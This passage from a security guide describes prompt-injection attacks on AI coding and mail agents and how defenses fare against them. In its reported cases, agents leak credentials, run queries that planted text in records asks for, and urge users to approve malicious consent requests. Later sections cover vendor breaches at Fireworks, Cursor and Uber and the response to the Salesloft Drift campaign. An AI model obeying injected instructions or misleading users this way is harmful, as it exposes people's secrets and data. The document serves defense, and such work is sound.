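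In 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan named a similar attack "Comment and Control." According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan and two colleagues used pull request titles, issues and comments to take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The agents leaked credentials through GitHub itself. **The harmful permission was the ability to run powerful tools on a machine that also held secrets.** A project's settings also mattered. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub's automation service withholds secrets by default from some pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository.

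All three companies confirmed the findings and paid the researchers, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none published an advisory. Google added more instructions to its agent's prompt, and Anthropic blocked one tool. Guan told SecurityWeek that both agents kept broader access than they needed. GitHub classified the problem as a known design limitation.

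In Okta's test, an agent leaked credentials without any hostile text. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, asked an OpenClaw agent to fill in an inquiry form for a fictitious pie business. The agent put its entire credential store in the email field, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token. It could do this because it was allowed to read every stored secret while sending data to a website. If a vault had held the secrets and made the calls that needed them, the agent would have had none to paste.

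This agent ran on a small model built without the usual safeguards, so the test is weak evidence about leading models. Claude models in Okta's other tests often refused risky requests. But in one test, an agent gave out a Gmail refresh token when asked, then warned that the user should revoke it.

### Model training and filters

Training a model to resist injected instructions protects it at services nobody has modified and in situations no rule covers. This resistance has also improved quickly. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Resistance improved again in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in September.

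A low average attack success rate can hide settings where attacks often succeed. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference. GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed into a chat well, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

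Newer models aren't always better on every test. Anthropic reported in its June system card that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found in the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. These findings can both be true because the card covers several tests, and Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on coding and computer use.

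The security company Reco published an example involving Claude Fable 5. A note in a customer record contained a command to look up an unrelated company's deals, and the agent ran the query despite instructions never to follow text in records. One example from a security vendor doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a strong model can break an explicit rule. Even if such an attack worked only 2% of the time, an attacker who tried it on 1,000 similar agents would succeed about 20 times.

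Filters remove or flag suspicious text before the model reads it. They can take little effort and work well against a specific trick. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Once a filter removed the hidden comments, no model carried out any. But this filter would not have removed the visible note in Hossen's test.

It would also disrupt legitimate work, because about two thirds of the AI-directed hidden text in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects coordinating their own agents. These projects may want to change their method anyway, since anyone who can comment can forge such a message. In ten projects, the hidden messages recorded approvals or skipped checks.

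Searching for suspicious phrases worked badly when Nakibly and Babo tried it on a month of GitHub posts. Of the 123 candidates left after initial filtering, 116 were false alarms, many of them security discussions that quoted attacks.

### Human approval

A person who asked an agent for a summary should notice if it requests approval for a payment. Requiring the person's approval can therefore stop an attack even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, provided the person sees the real request and has time to think about it.

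Frequent approval requests make users less likely to check each one. Invariant Labs notes that the application in its demonstration asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. In one of Okta's tests, an agent gave an attacker a Wi-Fi password because the user had chosen "always allow" for some saved passwords. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve them mechanically.

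People may also approve something without seeing the dangerous part. The Copilot version of "Comment and Control" worked only if a person assigned the issue to the agent, but the hostile text was in a hidden comment, so the issue could look harmless.

The agent's report can also mislead the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access review. In two others, it said the access was already approved. A user who followed the advice to approve would complete the attack themselves, much as in ordinary consent phishing, except that the advice would come from their own assistant. Hossen therefore recommends sending the service's decision directly to the user.

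Surapani and colleagues suggest that an approval screen show the exact action, its destination, the data involved and the outside text that influenced it. It should also let the user narrow the request. Limiting these screens to actions such as payments, deletions and permission changes would give people a reason to read them.

### Separating private data from untrusted text

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, reads hostile instructions and can send information out. Removing any one of these three prevents the agent from leaking private data to the attacker, even if the model follows every hostile instruction.

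Invariant Labs proposes a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. In its demonstration, the agent had already opened the public repository, so the rule would have blocked access to the private ones. The rule would also prevent a developer from having an agent change a library and update the programs that use it in the same session, if they are in separate repositories.

For agents that run automatically on GitHub, *GitInject* (2026) recommends keeping the access token out of files the agent can read and letting only project members or owners trigger the agent. The second measure would stop strangers' bug reports from triggering the agent. A project that wants an agent to answer those reports could run it without secrets or access to private repositories.

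Separation is harder for the mail assistant, because the inbox contains both the private data and the untrusted text. The company can still restrict how information leaves, for example by letting the agent write drafts but not send them. Even complete separation only prevents leaks. An agent with no private data could still follow a hostile instruction to delete files or make a payment.

After the MCP demonstration, GitHub (2025) added a narrower protection that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as tokens. This scan might have caught a leaked key, but not the user's salary or moving plans.

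Some research systems instead keep untrusted text out of the planning. In CaMeL, which Surapani and colleagues describe, a program works out the steps from the user's request and controls how they run. An email can supply a value, such as an invoice total, but can't add a payment to the plan. This works better for predictable tasks than for requests such as "do whatever this customer needs", where the next step depends on the customer's message.

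### Checking each request against the user's task

The same words can be an attack or a legitimate request. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an instruction to delete a file is harmless if the user asked for a cleanup and dangerous if it came from an outsider. A filter that checks only the wording has to block both or allow both.

Siu and colleagues would instead check four things:

- whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user authorized
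- whether the action serves that goal
- whether the instruction came from an authenticated source
- whether the data stays within its permissions

They present this as what a defense needs to establish, because no perfect method exists for finding which text caused a model's action.

Hossen's gate avoids that difficulty by comparing the request with what the user named, regardless of why the agent sent it. This makes it the strongest of these defenses when an action depends on a few exact details, such as a webhook address or a payee. It also works even if untrusted text has completely misdirected the model.

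The gate's main drawback is that users have to be specific. If a user asks an agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide, the gate rejects legitimate and hostile webhooks alike until the user repeats the request with the address. The list also has to cover every detail that matters. In the test, the service didn't compare the scope with the user's task, so an attacker's application could have asked for broader access to the right account. An attacker might also find an unchecked page that has the same effect.

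The service needs a signal that an agent is using the session, and it must receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter. A company can arrange this for its own applications but can't impose it on an outside service. For webhooks, the company can put the check in a proxy it controls, because the request contains the full address. A consent request is harder to check in a proxy because some of its details may exist only on the provider's server.

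Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off: a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the service, which often receives only a credential. Companies should start with checks on actions that grant access, move money or delete data, where a wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong approval. For a routine search or summary, a resistant model with narrow read access may be enough.

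A company can test such a defense with the four kinds of task that Hossen used: the attack, the same task with harmless text, an authorized request for the action, and a near miss in which the user and the page name different accounts. Without the authorized request, a service that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test pages shouldn't label the attack, and the results should count both the requests the agent sends and those that succeed.

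## Limiting what vendors hold and can reach

Checks on an agent's requests work only where a company can install them. A vendor may keep copies of the company's data on its own servers or hold a key to the company's storage. Someone who breaks into the vendor can use either without going through the company's agents. In autumn 2026, Uber, Notion and the coding-tool maker Cursor all reported such thefts, which traced back to Fireworks AI, a vendor that runs AI models for other companies.

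Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found third-party involvement in 30% of the breaches it examined, up from 15% a year earlier. That count includes attacks on flaws in software the victim had bought, so the share that began with a vendor's credentials or stored data is smaller. The figure predates all the incidents in this section.

### Three kinds of vendor access

| What the vendor has | Example | Who can make it useless to a thief | What people often miss |
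| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer's token or key for another service | OpenCode stored customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The service that issued it | Deleting the key from the vendor's platform doesn't revoke it |
| A key to the customer's own systems | Cursor gave Fireworks a key to a storage bucket | The customer | The key may keep working after the job ends |
| Customer data that contains secrets | Cursor's shared records of agent sessions included working credentials | Whoever issued each secret | Nobody may know which secrets the data contains |

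One vendor can have all three, as Fireworks did. It stored keys that its customers' test jobs needed, held Cursor's key to the bucket, and received chat transcripts from Notion. A customer that revokes its own key to Fireworks addresses only one of these.

A vendor's security certificate doesn't describe the access an individual customer gives it. The best-known example is SOC 2, a report in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls, such as how it approves staff access and responds to incidents. The auditor examines the vendor's own system, and much of a customer's exposure comes from the customer's own choices, so the report wouldn't normally list the key a customer issued, the permissions the customer attached to it, or the passwords in the customer's files.

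A SOC 2 report can help in choosing between vendors, but it doesn't rule out a break-in. Fast Track (2025), which runs a software platform for businesses, mentioned its SOC 2 certification in the same notice that disclosed an attack on two of its clients.

### The two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On October 6 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which summarizes the company's bulletins, the intruder had read the settings of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customer accounts. The settings included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. At that point Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers'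 datasets or models.

Fireworks' update of November 9 added account and billing information to the list of stolen data, along with datasets and unfinished models from a limited set of accounts. It also described a second way in, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on October 23, and the next day the intruder used the provider to reach the machines and run a program on them, which exposed more customer data. A customer that had assessed only Fireworks, and not its suppliers, would have missed this route.

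*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected the second entry the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25. Fireworks blames a criminal group that makes money from LLMjacking. It hasn't explained how the group first obtained the company's internal credentials.

David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion. The intruder read Uber's data on October 7, so the second entry can't explain that theft. Either entry could explain the losses at Cursor and Notion.

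### Cursor: from a read-only key to a malicious extension

Cursor used a storage bucket to share records of its coding agents' sessions, called traces, with Fireworks. Most were from 2025. They came from users who hadn't turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes the following chain:

1. The attacker obtained the key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied traces from the bucket.
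2. A small number of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor used. There they found archived source code, support conversations, and more credentials, some of which users had sent to the support team.
4. With a credential stolen from Cursor's internal data, the attacker gained write access to the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace.
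5. On October 29 the attacker placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache.

The key itself opened only a read-only bucket, so its permissions gave no sign that it could lead to the extension marketplace.

Cursor says less than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed, but credentials in agent traces still gave access to tools that Cursor itself used. The company hasn't explained why. Perhaps some of the traces came from its own employees' sessions.

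The malicious extension was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, based on requests for the affected versions. The attacker could probably control far fewer computers. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the extension collected details about each computer and tried to set up lasting remote access. On most computers the remote login failed because the extension lacked administrator rights. It still left behind the attacker's login key and some background programs, so removing the extension wasn't enough. Cursor told affected users to clean the computer, then use a different, trusted machine to replace every credential the affected computer could reach.

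The marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry. The malicious copy was never in that registry, so a user who checked there would have found nothing wrong.

Cursor also found errors in the attacker's code, which contributed to the failure of the remote login. Better code might have made that last step more harmful, but the attacker didn't need it to reach the marketplace, because stolen credentials had already given them access.

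### Uber: valid credentials and no alert

Uber had built a cloud storage environment for a vendor to work in, and it contained images of driver's licenses. On October 7, someone used credentials stolen from the vendor to open the images and extract names, home addresses, dates of birth and license numbers. IANS's *Uber reports vendor-linked data breach involving drivers' information* (2026) identifies the vendor as Fireworks. The theft affected 149,346 people in the United States, according to a Texas filing cited in Lazzaroni's *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (2026).

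CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid. Uber expected the vendor to log in and read license images, so an intruder with the vendor's credentials looked like the vendor. An alert would have had to check something besides the login, such as the network address or the number of images read. Uber hasn't published those details. If the intruder worked from Fireworks' own machines at an ordinary pace, even a well-designed alert might have missed the theft.

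The stolen credentials didn't work on any other Uber systems, so Uber had limited the vendor's access quite well. The harm came from what Uber had let the vendor reach.

### Notion: transcripts without names

Notion used Fireworks to run open models in its product and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use Notion AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the stolen data included Insights chat transcripts from less than 1% of workspaces. For most of these workspaces, the transcripts had no label identifying the writer or workspace. Those transcripts also left out the results of tool calls, which could have included the contents of private pages.

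Removing the labels protects people's privacy better than it protects their credentials, because a thief can use an API key pasted into a chat without knowing who wrote the message. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), dated five days after that version of the advisory, reports that Notion had disclosed that API keys for third-party services were exposed.

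Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of November 2, when only synthetic test data appeared to be affected. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning anyway and deleted all its data at Fireworks on November 4. Two days later, Fireworks warned that the intruder might have taken customer data.

On November 8, four days after Notion deleted the data, Fireworks gave Notion the affected dataset for analysis. A copy had apparently survived, perhaps as evidence for the investigation. Deleting data from a vendor reduces what a later intruder can take, but it may not remove every copy, and it can't retrieve what a thief has already copied.

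### Break-ins at four other vendors

OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, offers an optional service called Console that stores a team's own AI provider key and makes calls with it, so team members never see the key. Console therefore holds many customers' keys in one place. In October an intruder reached an old OpenCode system by a route the company hasn't disclosed. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that keys belonging to 1.4% of Console users were at risk.

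Some users reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700, though OpenCode hasn't confirmed that anyone copied or used a key. A budget set in Console wouldn't have limited such charges, because a thief with the key can call the provider directly. The customer has to set the limit at the provider.

**WorkOS** makes login software for other companies, so an attacker who broke into its main service might have done a lot of damage. The researcher's agent got in through a forgotten sales tool and took only sales and support records, which included excerpts from customers' Slack conversations. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports no evidence of access to its production services. WorkOS doesn't list credentials among the exposed data, but customers would be wise to check their own conversations for pasted keys.

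*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Northflank and Trigger.dev also disclosed break-ins. Northflank runs customers' applications, and Trigger.dev runs their background jobs. Applications and background jobs usually need keys for databases and other services, and customers often store those keys on the platform. A customer of either company should therefore check its own list of stored keys as well as the vendor's list of stolen data.

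### Eight steps for reducing vendor access

The steps below are in the order a company should take them. A "hop" is one step in an attacker's path.

| Step | Hop it could have cut at a Fireworks customer | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List what the vendor holds | None directly, but it could have drawn attention to Cursor's old traces | Staff time and the vendor's cooperation |
| Send less data | Cursor's bucket → old traces; Uber's storage → license images | Less material for training and analysis |
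| Remove secrets before sharing | Cursor's traces → its internal tools | Damage to useful data, and false confidence in the filter |
| Issue a separate key per purpose | Cursor's key → traces unrelated to the current job | More keys to track and replace |
| Restrict keys by network and time | Stolen credentials → Cursor's bucket or Uber's storage | Failures when the vendor's addresses change or a job overruns |
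| Monitor their use | Uber's storage → the remaining images, if the alert came early enough | False alarms and someone to investigate them |
| Agree notification times | Fireworks' stolen credentials → Uber's storage, possibly | Negotiation, and warnings that turn out to be unnecessary |
| Rehearse cut-off | Credentials in Cursor's internal data → its extension cache, if replaced in time | Staff time, some disruption and perhaps a second supplier |

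### Listing and reducing what the vendor has

The inventory of agents' credentials already names each holder, so sorting it by vendor gives a first list of what each vendor holds, except for copies of data. To find those, a company can check its storage settings for access by outside accounts, review its export jobs, and ask each team what it has uploaded. The list should record each dataset's age and purpose, and whether anyone has searched it for secrets.

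The vendor then has to tell the customer about what the customer can't see, including backups, debugging copies and the names of the vendor's own suppliers. The customer should ask which of those suppliers could reach its data or keys. It should also ask specifically about research and test machines, because the second Fireworks intrusion came through them. If the vendor won't name all its suppliers, the customer can treat that part of the path as unknown.

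Someone should repeat this review when a contract is up for renewal and whenever a project ends. The end of a project is probably the more useful time, because the team still remembers what it sent.

To send a vendor less data, a company can first work out what the task needs. Uber hasn't explained in detail what its vendor did with the license images, but if the vendor's job was to extract text from them, Uber could have deleted each image from the shared storage after the extraction. For testing, invented data may be enough. The first dataset that Fireworks reported to Notion consisted of invented data, and its loss harmed no customer.

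A vendor's promise of "zero data retention" may cover less than a buyer expects. 杨 reports that Fireworks applies it by default to its ordinary model service and some other products, and that the company found no evidence of stolen prompts or outputs from them. But jobs that process large files in batches need storage. According to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026), a separate setting blocks such jobs across a whole account. It is off by default, and turning it on doesn't delete existing files, which the customer has to remove itself.

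### Removing secrets before sharing

Although no filter finds every secret, a company should search its data for secrets before sending it to a vendor, because a filter at the vendor works only after the vendor has received them.

The filter may even miss whole categories of data. LangSmith, a service that records agents' activity, lets developers hide a model's output from the record. But according to IBM's *Security Bulletin*, earlier versions of its software ignored this setting when a model streamed its answer piece by piece, as is usual in chat applications, and recorded each piece in full. A developer who tested the setting only on complete answers would have missed the flaw. A better test is to plant fake credentials in prompts, complete answers, streamed answers, tool results and error messages, then search the exported files for them.

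Even a good filter may not be enough for a large dataset. Suppose a company shares *N* traces, a share *p* of them contain a working key, and the filter misses a share *m* of those keys. If the keys occur independently, the chance that at least one gets through is approximately

1 − e^(−*Npm*).

The table assumes that one trace in 10,000 contains a key.

| Traces shared | No filter | Filter misses 5% | Filter misses 1% |
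| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 39% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5% | 1% |

With a million traces, a filter that catches 99% of keys still fails more often than not. Keeping only 10,000 traces gives a much better result, even with the weaker filter. These percentages are only a guide, because real keys don't occur independently: one careless developer may paste the same key into many sessions. But they still support reducing the dataset before spending heavily on a better filter.

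Filtering also damages some data. A filter that replaces every long random string will remove harmless identifiers that a model needs to make sense of a program. A company can keep the full version in its own systems and share the filtered one, but it then has to store both.

### Narrowing the keys a vendor receives

Vendors, like agents, should have a separate key for each purpose. A company in Notion's position could use one key for running models and another for classifying chats. If the chat data leaked, the company could cancel the second key and keep the product working while it investigated. The keys have to give access to different resources, because two keys to the same bucket help with tracing but don't reduce the data a thief can copy.

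The same rule applies to keys a vendor uses at other services. OpenCode's customers were advised to give each tool its own provider key, which also makes unexpected charges easier to trace.

A network restriction makes a service refuse a key unless the request comes from an approved address. After the attack, Cursor extended such restrictions across its service providers "where possible". They are not always practical because many cloud vendors share addresses among customers or change them without much warning. Restricting a key to a range that thousands of other companies also use gives little protection, and an outdated range blocks the vendor's own requests.

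A network restriction also fails if the attacker sends requests from the vendor's own machines. In the second intrusion, the intruder ran a program on Fireworks' research machines, so a rule that allowed requests from those machines would have allowed the intruder's too. Whether a network restriction would have helped Cursor and Uber depends on where the thief used the credentials, which neither company has disclosed.

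A time limit works in either case once the key has expired. Most of Cursor's stolen traces were from 2025, yet the key could still open them in the autumn of 2026. If Fireworks had finished with them, a key set to expire at the end of the job would have been useless to the thief. If Fireworks still needed the traces, Cursor could have opened the bucket only while a job was running. Time limits require someone to renew access when a job runs late.

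### Monitoring, notice and cut-off

Vendor activity is often more regular than employees', so some changes are easier to notice. A company can record which files a vendor normally reads, how many it reads per hour, and from where, then set an alert for large departures from that pattern and a hard limit on the rate. WorkOS had no such limit on its internal tool. An agent first entered the tool on October 25 and took records in bulk on October 30. The company learned of it only after an employee noticed heavy use of a connected system. A limit would have slowed the copying even if nobody had been watching. It would also slow an unusually large but legitimate job, so someone needs the authority to raise it temporarily.

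Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on October 6, the intruder read Uber's data on October 7, and Fireworks told Uber on October 9. Uber then cut the connection. A warning on October 6 could have prevented the theft if Uber had acted on it the same day, but Fireworks may not have known by then that its intruder could reach Uber.

A contract should therefore require the vendor to notify the customer as soon as it suspects that someone has misused credentials that can open the customer's systems, without waiting to confirm which customers lost data. A 24-hour limit would be reasonable, though it would have been too slow for Uber if the theft came early on October 7. Some of these warnings will prove unnecessary. Small customers may have little power to change a large vendor's standard terms, and if so, they should put more effort into the earlier steps.

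Customers should treat the first notice as provisional. Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026) reports that investigators did not establish until October 13 that the thief had used the credentials on Uber's data. Fireworks' early findings about other customers' datasets also turned out to be incomplete. Notion was sensible to disconnect while the loss seemed harmless, even though the theft had already happened.

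Cutting off a vendor can interrupt a company's own product. Notion had to turn off Insights. Cursor moved all its model traffic away from Fireworks and temporarily shut down more services than the evidence required, which disrupted some features for users. Rehearsing the cutoff lets a company find these dependencies before an incident and decide which features it can do without. If the vendor runs the models behind a product, the company may need a second supplier ready to take over, and it should test that the product works acceptably with that supplier.

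The rehearsal should also cover secrets in data the vendor has received. Disabling Fireworks' key protected Cursor's bucket but not the accounts that could be opened with credentials in the stolen traces. The team can pick a sample of shared data, identify every secret in it, find who can revoke each one and time how long this takes. It can also plant a test credential, revoke it and try to use it. If the service still accepts the credential, the procedure needs fixing.

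## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

Even a company that can revoke credentials quickly must first notice that someone is misusing one. A thief with valid credentials leaves the same basic log entries as the rightful holder, as happened at Uber. But something else usually differs, such as where the requests come from or which records the thief asks for. Google, Salesloft and a victim all published details of the Salesloft Drift campaign of August 2025, which shows these differences well.

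### The Salesloft Drift campaign

Companies put Drift's chat assistant on their websites, and many connected it to Salesforce. Drift's owner, Salesloft, therefore held OAuth tokens for those companies' Salesforce accounts.

Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, dates the start of the intrusion to March 22, 2025, in findings published on Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June, the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub account to search for secrets, download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered GitHub or the Amazon environment. In its final summary, Mandiant adds that the attackers used GitHub personal access tokens and stole secrets from environment variables. One of those secrets may have given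 them access to the Amazon environment, but Mandiant doesn't confirm this in the summary.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the theft from Salesforce accounts lasted from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers exported support cases, accounts, user lists and sales records, then searched the copies for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's researchers concluded that credentials were the main target. Google said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected, though SC Media reports the figure without "potentially."

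On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of the Drift application's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft said, wrongly, that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, some of which may have kept working for eight days after the first revocation. It also advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

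Salesloft later replaced the keys that identify its application to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. It couldn't invalidate the API keys that customers had given Drift, so customers had to revoke those at each service. Drift was offline from September 5 to September 16. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion also runs to September 5, so the attackers may have kept some access to Drift's systems after the August revocation.

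### The theft from Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services for websites, published a detailed timeline of the attackers' activity. All times are in UTC.

| Time | What the attackers did |
| --- | --- |
| August 9, 11:51 | Tested an API token for Cloudflare's own service, which was invalid |
| August 12, 22:14 | Logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and listed the types of record in it |
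| August 13, 19:33 | Studied the structure of support cases and ran a first broad query |
| August 14, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and looked up the limits on API use |
| August 16, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| August 17, 11:11 | Switched to a new network address and copied the text of the cases in under three and a half minutes |
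| August 17, 11:15 | Deleted the export job |

Deleting the job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that the deletions had not affected the logs.

Cloudflare first heard of the theft on August 23, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. It searched the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. It found no suspicious activity connected to them. Elastic, a search software company, received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found that Drift Email had exposed one of its mailboxes. Customers should check their own logs even when a vendor has not notified them.

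The export was too fast for an analyst to stop once it had started. But the attackers had first logged in 109 hours earlier, so an alert about that login would have given Cloudflare four and a half days to act.

### Differences that can reveal a thief

| Difference | Example from the Drift campaign | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source network | Requests from addresses that Drift didn't use | The vendor moves its servers, or the thief works from them |
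| Client software | A program that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" | The thief copies the real application's name |
| Volume | The text of Cloudflare's support cases in one export | The application makes its first full copy, or the thief works slowly |
| Time | Two days of silence, then an export on a Sunday | The agent normally works at all hours |
| Object types | Lists of users and the history of support teams | The vendor adds a feature |
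| Actions outside the task | Looking up API limits and deleting an export job | Nobody has recorded what the task is |

The source network is probably the best signal that a vendor's connection is being misused. Salesloft gave its partners a list of Drift's addresses and told them to treat any successful connection from another address as suspect. The list has to be specific. Drift ran on Amazon's cloud, and the attackers used an Amazon cloud address for their first five days of activity at Cloudflare, so a rule that allowed all Amazon addresses would have let them through.

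The name of the client software is easy to check, but an attacker can fake it because each program chooses the name it sends. Some names are also too common to be useful. Many legitimate scripts use "python-requests", a standard tool that appeared in the Drift campaign.

Object types and actions are more useful for detecting misuse when an agent has a narrow task. An assistant that summarizes mail does not need to create a forwarding rule or search five years of messages for the word "password". An agent with a broad task might do either legitimately, so a defender would have to compare the action with the user's request.

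A company can also plant a canary credential, which opens nothing but raises an alarm when anyone tries to use it. The Drift attackers searched stolen records for keys and tested at least one token, so a canary in an old support case might have exposed them. A canary would produce few false alarms because no real program uses it. The alarm would come only after the attackers had copied the record, but it could still give the company time to replace the real keys.

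### The logs this requires

The service that holds the data usually has the most useful logs. Three months after the Drift attack, attackers abused Gainsight's Salesforce connection too, and Gainsight told customers that its own logs wouldn't help them much. In Gainsight's running account of the incident, *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*, Krempges (2025) called Salesforce's logs the authoritative source.

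| What the defender needs to know | Where to look | Common gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which application logged in, and from where | The data service's login history | Short retention |
| Which records it read or exported | Query and API logs | Salesforce has sold its detailed version, Event Monitoring, as an add-on |
| Which messages it opened | The mail provider's audit log | Microsoft charged extra for this record until an attack on US government mailboxes in 2023 |
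| Which repositories it copied | GitHub's audit log | Limited to the enterprise plan, with seven days' retention for copying events |
| Who created a grant, key or account | Administrators' audit logs | Often separate from the login logs |
| What the user asked the agent to do | The agent platform's task records | No shared identifier to match them with the service's logs |

Vendors change their plans, so a company should check what its contract includes, then make a test request and look for it in the logs. Larsen and colleagues advised Drift customers to ask Salesforce support for the attackers' exact queries. For a customer without Event Monitoring, this may have been the only way to learn what the attackers read. If logs are kept only briefly, the company should copy them to storage that the connected applications can't change.

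### Choosing an alert threshold

Suppose a company connects 40 outside applications to its customer records and counts how many records each application reads each hour. This produces 28,800 counts in a 30-day month. In normal use, an application reads more than 1,000 records in 1% of hours and more than 20,000 in 0.01% of hours. In 2% of hours, it connects from an unfamiliar address because the vendor has changed something. The table assumes that both thieves work from outside the vendor's network.

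| Alert rule | False alarms a month | Staff time at 15 minutes each | Thief taking 100,000 records an hour | Thief taking 4,000 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1,000 records | 288 | 72 hours | Caught | Caught |
| More than 20,000 records | About 3 | 45 minutes | Caught | Missed |
| More than 1,000 records from an unfamiliar address | About 6 | 1.5 hours | Caught | Caught |

If one real theft happens each year, the first rule produces nearly 3,500 false alarms for each real alarm. An analyst who has dismissed thousands of these alarms will probably dismiss the real one too. The third rule catches the same two thieves with about 70 false alarms a year.

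The third rule misses any thief who works from the vendor's own machines. Using the second and third rules together would catch the faster thief there too, with at most nine false alarms a month. The figure of six also assumes that large reads and new addresses are unrelated. But a vendor that moves to new servers may read everything again from the new addresses, causing a burst of false alarms. Asking vendors to announce such moves would help.

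An hourly count would have been too slow to catch the data export at Cloudflare. The second rule would work better as a hard limit, though it would interrupt legitimate work about three times a month.

### The response procedure

1. **Preserve the logs.** Start copying the logs that expire soonest, and record the application's identifier, its scopes and the account it uses. Don't wait for the copying to finish before starting step 2.
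2. **Revoke the grants and refresh tokens.** Do this at the service that holds the data, and cancel access tokens too if the service allows it. Block the application so that employees can't approve it again.
3. **End the sessions.** Sign out every affected account and disable any account that exists only for the integration.
4. **Rotate the secrets in the exposed data.** Search everything the thief could have read, and start with the secrets that have the widest reach.
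5. **Look for new access.** Check for grants, keys, guest users, forwarding rules and automated workflows that appeared after the first suspicious login.
6. **Confirm that the old credentials fail.** Try each one with a harmless request, and watch the logs for any later success.

Revoking tokens is unlikely to destroy evidence. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says Salesforce confirmed that its logs remained intact after it revoked Gainsight's tokens. Deleting the integration's account or uninstalling the application might remove useful records, so those steps can wait.

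Resetting a password can leave OAuth grants in place, and it does not revoke API keys or any secret the attacker has already copied. In the Drift campaign, resetting employees' passwords alone would not have cancelled the tokens that Salesloft held.

The order matters because an attacker who still has access can undo the later steps. If a company ends the sessions but leaves a refresh token working, the attacker can get a new access token immediately. If it sends a new database password to a mailbox the attacker can read, the attacker gets that too. The company has to cut off the attacker before searching for any access they have added, or they could create another key after the search.

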